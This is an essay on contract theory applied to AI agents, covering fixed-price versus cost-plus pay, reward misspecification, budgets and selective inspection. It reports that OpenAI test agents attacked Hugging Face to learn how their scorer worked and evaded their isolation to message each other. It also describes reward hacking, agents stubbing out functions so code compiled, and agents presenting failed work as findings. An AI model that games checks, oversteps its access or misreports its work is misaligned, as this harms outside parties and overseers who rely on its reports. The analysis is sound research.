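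The cost-plus job is more open, because the town can keep changing its mind about the railings and nobody has written down when the bridge is good enough. Yet the firm earns a fee of 8 whether the bridge costs 100 or 130, so it has no financial reason to enlarge the job, and it has a reason to finish if its crew could be earning a fee elsewhere. The contract that defines the result more tightly therefore gives the contractor the stronger drive.

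A contractor on a fixed fee can still have reasons to do more. Williamson's defence contractors could win later work, and a designer who hopes for a prize may push for an elegant bridge at the town's expense.

The weak drive also depends on the fee staying fixed. A fee set as a percentage of cost, which US federal law forbids, would give the contractor a reason never to finish a job with no defined end. *War Economy*, a history of New Zealand's wartime economy, describes contracts of this kind as "an incentive to inefficiency and spinning out the job".

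The *FAR Overhaul* extends the federal ban on percentage fees to subcontracts unless the main contract has a firm fixed price. A 1940 law on military purchases, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in a 1945 case, also banned percentage fees but let the Secretary of War go on using fixed ones. The U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* caps the fixed fee, normally at 10 percent of the cost that the agency estimates at signing. Overspending therefore can't raise the fee, though a contractor still gains from a high estimate at the start. Contractors want profit as much as before, but they lose the most direct way to increase it by spending more.

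### Rewarded and unrewarded tasks

A strong drive towards a defined result also affects parts of the work that nobody defined. Holmstrom and Milgrom ask why home remodelling contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Commercial construction contracts often do.

In their model, the builder divides its attention between something the owner can measure, such as speed, and something she can't, such as care over details. They assume that people enjoy work enough to give a certain amount of attention without extra pay. Suppose the builder willingly gives ten hours a week. If the owner pays a flat sum, she can ask for six hours on the details and four on the schedule, and the builder has no reason to object. If she adds a bonus for speed, an hour on the schedule earns money and an hour on the details earns nothing,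 so the builder spends all ten hours on the schedule. A job done without any care is worth nothing in the model, so flat pay is best even for a builder that doesn't mind risk.

The result depends on extreme assumptions. If a careless job were still worth something, or if an hour spent on the schedule took less than an hour away from the details, a small bonus for speed might be right. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge another explanation, that owners change their home designs so often that a deadline clause would mean little. But their account explains the difference between home and commercial building well, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can reward speed without losing quality.

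Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend restricting what else workers may do when their work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to do more personal business in office hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to get back to selling. Flat pay and strict rules should therefore go together, as they do in the clerk's contract.

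Rewards also encourage people to raise the measure without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students to improve her own performance rating. Gibbons gives a formula for how strong a reward should be when this is possible. Suppose a unit of useful effort raises both the value of the work and the measure by 1, while a unit of gaming raises the measure by g and the value by nothing. The best reward per unit of the measure is then

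**1 / (1 + g²)**

The reward should be 1 if gaming does nothing, a half if gaming works as well as honest effort, and a tenth if it works three times as well.

Developers face the same problem when they train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to it. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. They conclude that if the designer can't reward something that matters, it is sometimes better to leave out the reward for another task, even one that is easy to measure.

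### An agent that must deliver one bridge

Suppose a town asks an AI agent to deliver one footbridge that the town's inspector accepts by 1 June, a task that looks completely bounded. Once the bridge is up, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector will reject it. Each extra round of checks and repairs costs $50,000 and halves that chance.

A firm that receives $3 million on acceptance would pay for two rounds. The first cuts the risk of rejection by 5 points, which is worth $150,000 to the firm, and the second cuts it by 2.5 points, which is worth $75,000. A third would be worth only $37,500, less than the $50,000 it costs, so the firm stops. But an agent that values only acceptance would keep going. After twenty rounds it has spent $1 million and cut the chance of rejection to about one in ten million, and a twenty-first round would still improve the odds, so it stops only when it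 reaches the deadline or the budget runs out.

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its page *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. The footbridge has a place and a date, but it doesn't meet the condition of limited effort.

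Arbital's example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which has to fill a cauldron by 1pm. A full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0, so filling a second cauldron would add nothing. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always makes success slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

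*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* calls this the over-verification problem and explains that people rarely have it because they have several aims, and checking one takes time from the others. The firm in the example stops after two rounds because it has other uses for $50,000.

One remedy is to make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. If the rule were "find a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of acceptance", the agent could stop after one round of checks. Arbital describes this kind of rule as a genuine task, as far as its contributors can tell.

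However, the rule sets a minimum but no maximum. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains that a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance of success also passes, no matter how extreme it is. So does a plan to build a second agent that maximises the chance of success, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid it. A bridge buyer would have the same problem if an easygoing main contractor handed the whole job to a ruthless subcontractor.

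The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. Roughly, it takes the range of things that might ordinarily happen and aims for one chosen at random from, say, the best 1 percent. This makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so a one-in-a-million outcome has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance. The drawback is that an agent held close to the ordinary may never reach results that are good but very unlikely.

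These proposals assume that a designer can write the agent's decision rule. Developers train today's agents instead, and nobody can directly set an agent's threshold to 95 percent. Learning how such an agent behaves when it is unsure of success therefore requires observing it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on a benchmark that, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026), asks models to exploit known security flaws. Each agent had a set assignment that it would pass or fail. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

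METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed primarily motivated by learning how the automatic scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. Some assignments were impossible by mistake, and agents given one were looking for a way to pass anyway.

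The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they kept looking for a way around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the answers would have passed. Like the broomstick, the agents carried on after reaching the result because they were not sure it would count. The comparison is not exact, since the broomstick is almost sure of success and the agents expected to fail.

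Another difference from the bridge agent is that some of these agents risked failing their own assignments by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that valued only passing its own assignment would not do this. METR's account of the motive is an inference. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

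OpenAI had tried to limit the agents' resources as well as the result. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The agents seem to have stopped because their running time ended, not because they considered the job done.

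METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an agent's goal can be as narrow as passing one test without limiting the means it uses.

### The limits on human contractors

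A roofer might profit from breaking into the building inspector's office to learn how he judges roofs, but roofers don't do this, even under fixed-price contracts. A defender of fixed prices could therefore say that the contract hardly needs to limit the contractor's aim, because the law, liability, the effort required and other clients keep contractors within reasonable bounds.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the same point with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. A person working on the same terms walks around it. Her contract does not mention the vase either, but if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract.

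Some of these limits weaken when the contractor is an AI agent. The cost of effort limits a firm because its own people do the work and its owners pay them. An agent doesn't get tired, and its operator pays for the computing. Competing work also limits a firm, since another month on one bridge delays the next. But an operator can start another copy of an agent for the next job, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests. Computing capacity is scarce, so the operator may cut a run short, but the agent itself loses nothing by continuing.

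Liability works only through people and companies. An agent owns nothing that a court could take, so the law has to give its operator a reason to restrain it, much as it gives employers a reason to restrain their staff. That can work if the operator sees what the agent is doing, but OpenAI did not.

Reputation has the same weakness. If an agent's run ends with the assignment, it has no future business to lose, though its developer does.

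Knowledge of what other people would object to does seem to carry over. The agents in METR's transcripts recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignments but joined in anyway. They therefore differ from the robot, whose reward left out the vase. About 500 of the agents exchanging messages did not join, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the vast majority of those active on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part.

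Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could solve the problem by building a fixed list of norms into an AI system, because they think this is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, the robot should knock over the vase if it has to. They want AI systems to be able to consult the rules and customs around them, as the human carrier does. But the carrier also has something to lose if she ignores them, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had nothing to lose.

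## Specifying work for AI agents

An AI agent may lack a human contractor's reasons to hold back, but it is much cheaper to instruct and redirect. In the Bajari–Tadelis model, the choice of contract depends on the costs of writing the specification, changing the work and checking the contractor, and on how much a contractor saves when it bears its own costs. All of these change when the worker is an AI agent, and the lower cost of changing the work probably matters most. If a correction takes one more message, a buyer has little reason to describe the work in advance, even when she easily could.

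### The cost of writing the specification

An AI model can turn a page of notes into a draft specification in minutes. It can also prompt the buyer to address cases they left out, such as a public holiday that falls during someone's leave. In the Bajari–Tadelis model, a lower design cost favours a detailed specification and a fixed price. If AI halved that cost in the worked example, the buyer would switch to cost-plus at a complexity of 66 instead of 33.

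But somebody still has to answer the questions, and the hospital that ordered the screen showing free beds could not have answered them until its nurses had used it. A model may also fill a gap with a plausible rule that nobody at the hospital chose. A buyer who doesn't read the draft closely will trust the longer specification too much, which is dangerous if she then agrees to a fixed price.

Agents can ask too many questions. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000.

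Asking too few questions may be worse, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask could reveal something about its aims. An agent that shares the user's aims loses little if she overrules it, so it has less reason to avoid asking than an agent with different aims. Counting the questions would not be enough, because an agent with different aims could ask only about matters on which it and the user already agree.

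### The cost of changing course

When a builder's plans fail, the client and the builder bargain over the price while the crew waits. When a user types a correction, an AI agent redoes the work without bargaining, for the price of the computing.

A buyer should write a fuller specification only if

**extra drafting cost < reduction in the chance of a change × cost of a change**

Suppose a charity wants a program that turns its donation records into yearly tax letters. A careful specification takes $400 of the manager's time and leaves a 10 percent chance that the program will need changing. A brief instruction takes $20 and leaves a 60 percent chance. With a human contractor, a change costs $1,000 in rework, delay and argument. With an agent, it costs $40, mostly for the time the manager spends spotting the mistake. The table shows the average combined cost of drafting and changes.

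| | Careful specification | Brief instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Human contractor | $500 | $620 |
| AI agent | $404 | $44 |
| AI agent that also cuts the drafting cost to $100 | $104 | $44 |

The tax letters are equally easy to specify in every row, but the manager should write a specification only for the human contractor. Someone who saw only her one-line instruction to the agent might wrongly conclude that the letters were impossible to specify in advance.

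In the Bajari–Tadelis model, too, the buyer wants less complete plans when a failed design costs her less. At a complexity of 25, if a failed design costs her 20 under a fixed price, she pays for plans that are 80 percent complete. If that loss fell to 2, she would want plans only 8 percent complete, although a full set would cost no more than before. Whether to use a fixed price is then a separate question, which depends on whether it still makes production cheaper.

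Changes are cheap only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. If the agent has already posted 3,000 letters with the wrong totals, correcting them might cost $5,000. A careful specification would then cost $600 on average, even with cheap drafting, and a brief instruction would cost $3,020. The manager could also ask for ten sample letters first and leave posting for a second stage, which would make mistakes cheap to correct again without a longer specification.

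### Incomplete contracts and reward functions

Before people could instruct agents in ordinary sentences, developers had to specify what they wanted through reward functions. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would state the contractor's reward for every action in every circumstance, and a perfect reward function would do the same for an AI system, but neither is usually possible. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

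They matched the reasons for the two kinds of gap:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting take time and money | So do engineering and design |
| A court could not verify some things | No known method can teach some things |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
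| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill them |
| A party hides what it knows, or leaves terms vague on purpose | Designers withhold information from the system, or the system hides information to protect its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them, as economists do with incomplete contracts.

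The comparison needs some adjustment for today's agents. A user instructing a trained agent is more like an employer than the designer of a reward function, because she relies on what the agent has already learned. She can also revise more often, since she only has to write another sentence, while a designer who changes the reward has to retrain the system. Planned renegotiation, one of several reasons in the table, therefore becomes the usual way of working.

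They also describe how cheap changes could fail. Just as a contractor can hold out for more money before accepting new terms, a sufficiently capable AI system might resist a new goal because adopting it would mean doing worse on the old one. A system that is unsure what people want might instead welcome a correction as information. They call this part of their analysis speculative, but the charity's calculation depends on the agent giving up its first assignment without resisting.

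Instead of adding terms to a contract, an economist might suggest selling the business to the person who runs it, who then gains from good decisions whether or not a contract specified them. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for the wider results of its work. Google's photo-tagging software once labelled black people as gorillas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers of such a system might also reward it for advertising revenue, keeping staff and avoiding bad publicity, all of which an offensive label would probably hurt. The wider reward covers more of what the company cares about, but it makes the system's aim less bounded, giving a capable system unwanted reasons to influence employees and newspapers.

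### Who pays for the computing

Many providers charge for AI models by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. A user who pays this way and sets a cap has something close to a time-and-materials contract with a ceiling.

| | Time and materials with a ceiling | Billing by usage with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Rate per hour | Rate per token |
| The buyer's risk | More hours than expected | More tokens than expected |
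| What the buyer can see | Who does the work, and for how long | The bill and the output |
| Who earns more if the work takes longer | The contractor | The provider, but not the agent |
| At the limit | The contractor stops or asks for more money | The software stops the agent |

At $5 per million tokens, a job that a user expects to take 4 million tokens would cost her $20. If it takes 40 million, she pays $200. With a $50 cap, she pays $50 and may get nothing she can use. Like a federal cost ceiling, the cap limits what she pays but doesn't guarantee a result.

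An AI provider's work is harder to inspect than a building contractor's. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, note that a provider can charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. They cite research that found this hard to detect from the responses alone. A client who pays programmers by the hour can at least interview them. A fixed price would not remove the temptation, since the provider would keep the savings.

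An agent gains nothing from a long job or a short one, so its spending need not follow either party's interest. The two agents that ran up the $47,000 bill had no reason to stop. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents $3,000 each in model credits, plus computing for experiments. Both could see how much they had left, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. One spent about a third of its credits and the other about two fifths, and both stopped with hours to spare, although by their own reviews their work was not good enough. A human contractor is more likely to spend up to a cap.

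### Explicit limits on resources

Ye and Tan propose that users give every agent a contract with seven parts:

- the input it will receive
- the output it must produce
- the tools and skills it may use
- its budget for tokens, searches, money and other resources
- its time limit
- the conditions that count as success
- the events that end the contract regardless

An agent that reviews code changes might work under a contract that limits it to 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. A separate program keeps count and stops the agent when it reaches a limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled. An agent that delegates to other agents has to divide its own budget among them, so a chain of delegation can't use more than the user allowed at the start.

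The success conditions could also stop an agent that would otherwise keep checking its work indefinitely. If the footbridge contract ended as soon as the inspector accepted the bridge, the agent could not go on to a twenty-first round of repairs. It could still do as many rounds as the budget allowed before the inspection. The limits also do not specify which of the methods its tools allow are acceptable.

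Ye and Tan tried the limits on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the two agents had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular notices of what remained. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
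| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90 percent. The token ceiling can't explain the whole reduction, since even the unlimited pairs averaged less than 50,000 tokens. Fewer rounds and the notices probably explain much of it, along with a few runs with very high token use that a limit would have cut short.

The unlimited pairs solved five more of the 70 problems, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the contract saved too little to justify the lost solutions. The unlimited pairs used about 2.2 million more tokens in total, or 436,000 for each extra solution. At $5 per million tokens, that is about $2.20 per extra solution, much less than a programmer would charge. The limits make more sense as protection against runs like the one that cost $47,000.

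Agents can also exceed their token budgets. A monitor gets the token count for a model call only after the call has finished, so it can prevent the next call but not stop the current one. In another of the experiments, the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

### Checking with automatic tests

A buyer who gives brief instructions and then corrects the work has to check every result. Software seems to suit this way of working because a computer can run thousands of tests at almost no cost, but tests are a form of specification, and people who write them make the same mistakes as people who write contracts.

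SWE-bench gives an AI agent a report of a fault in a real program and runs hidden tests on the repair. In 2024, OpenAI paid software engineers to remove the unfair problems. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and 500 of the 1,699 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, which one of its models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138.

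- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. One set of tests would not run unless the repair included a function with a particular name.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests required extra functions. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

These rates are high partly because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16 percent of the full set, though the 362 problems that were not audited may contain more.

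OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A largely automated review found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. By then, the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete repairs or because the models guessed an unstated requirement.

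Memory may have helped too. In the earlier audit, one model passed a problem that required a particular setting missing from the description. It recalled the setting from the published notes for a later version of the program. An old business partner might fill such a gap similarly, but the model's memory would not help with a new customer's private code.

The audits are weaker evidence about how well people can specify software when they try. As OpenAI points out, the tasks came from projects whose contributors had often discussed a change at length, so the description was only one part of a conversation. The tests also checked one particular solution. Still, three reviewers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified as fair and self-contained. For at least 82 of them, the reviewers missed that a competent programmer could follow the description and still fail the tests.

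### Paying after selective inspection

A thorough check by a person finds more than a quick automatic one but costs more. Saig and colleagues propose a contract in which the user runs a cheap check first and pays for a detailed inspection only after certain results. The user announces in advance which results will lead to an inspection and what she will pay the provider in each case. The contract is meant to give the provider a financial reason to run the better model, since the user can't observe which model it runs.

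Suppose a provider can use a good model that costs it 10 per job or a cheap one that costs 2. Work from the good model passes a quick test 90 percent of the time, and work from the cheap one 50 percent. If the user pays only for work that passes, she has to offer 20 to get the provider to use the good model. She then pays 18 per job on average, and the provider earns 8 after its cost of 10. It would also earn 8 on average with the cheap model (10 − 2), so it is just willing to use the good one.

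Now suppose a detailed inspection costs 5 and passes 90 percent of the good model's work but only 10 percent of the cheap model's, independently of the quick test.

| What the user does | Average payment to provider | Average inspection cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test only | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Inspects every job | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Inspects only jobs that pass the quick test | 10.0 | 4.5 | 14.5 |

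With selective inspection, she pays about 12.3 for each job that passes both checks and nothing for the rest. If an inspection cost 10, the total would be 20 for inspecting every job and 19 for inspecting selectively, and she would do better to rely on the quick test.

In this calculation, tests that wrongly pass work cost the user more than tests that wrongly fail it. If 30 percent of the quick tests reject everything, the user must offer a larger reward for each pass, but fewer jobs pass, so her average payment stays at 18. If 30 percent accept everything instead, the cheap model passes much more often and her average payment rises to about 26.6. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro judged tests that check too little to be the main flaw in 9.4 percent of its tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the largely automated review.

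Saig and colleagues tested selective inspection on two sets of published benchmark results. For general questions, the quick check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a person's comparison with another model's answer. In the best contract, the user inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for a good one, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This left the user 14 percent better off than the best contract without selective inspection. For SWE-bench repairs, the quick check was a small set of tests and the inspection was a larger one. When inspection was cheap, the best policy was to inspect work that passed all the quick tests. When it cost more, the best policy was to inspect work that failed them all, and when it cost more still, to inspect nothing.

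No provider has worked under these contracts. The gains come from calculations that assume, for example, that a good answer is worth $2. The scheme also requires an inspector who can recognise good work, and the cost of inspection can use up the whole benefit. In one example, the better model costs the provider 1 and produces a result worth 2. The user can't tell which model the provider used without an inspection that costs 1, so she gains nothing whether or not she inspects.

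### Work that an existing program defines

In the model, a buyer who already owned tested drawings for a hospital could fix the price of building a second one, however intricate it was. A large software project in 2026 came close to this case. The creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have taken a year.

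The old program defined the result, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour file by file. Bun already had tests with about a million checks, written in a third language so that they worked on both versions. Queensland's managers also asked for a like-for-like payroll replacement, but they had no similar way to check that the copy was right.

Sumner still had to specify the method. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate the patterns in the old code, and had it write up the conclusions as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

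The instructions had gaps anyway. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents working on the same files were interfering with each other's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some did this by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A contractor who had met the letter of such a requirement might have asked for a change order.

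The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the computing bill at roughly $165,000. Anthropic owns both Bun and the model, so Sumner may have had less reason than an outside customer to keep the bill down. Most of the details come from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, but there is some independent confirmation that the new version works well enough to use. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the names of 563 of the new Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

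### Work that only a question defines

At the other extreme, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. They gave each question to an agent with six days and $3,000 of credits, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

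The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

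A more detailed specification might have helped a little, but the agents also ignored parts of the one they had. The conference allowed nine pages and would have rejected both papers unread because they ran onto a tenth. Anybody can check a page limit in seconds, but the quality of the research was hard to check. After months on the same question, the authors could recognise good research but could not have reduced that judgment to a list of tests.

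The agents had a cheaper check but used it badly. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Since both papers were poor, the rejections don't show that the AI reviewer could have recognised a good one.

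The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with a different model and different software produced much the same failures, so a fault in the original setup is less likely to explain them.

Changing an agent's instructions partway through is easy, but Kirgis and colleagues rarely did so because they wanted to find out what agents could do without help. Someone who looked at the persona project after five hours could have told the agent to go back to the ideas it had dropped. That would have taken one message, though the agents' response to the AI reviews gives some reason to doubt that they would have acted on it well. Open-ended instruction depends on a person who keeps checking the work and knows what good work is, much like the product owner on an agile project.

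An agent's failure at a job is also poor evidence that the job was impossible to specify. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, each with evidence of its market value. In October 2025, the agents could complete less than 3 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. Customers had evidently described such projects well enough for people to complete them, so the agents failed mostly because they lacked the ability. That score is too old to describe current agents, but the distinction between what agents can't do and what customers can't specify still applies to the two research papers, whose original researchers started from the same questions and spent months finding out what a good answer would look like.
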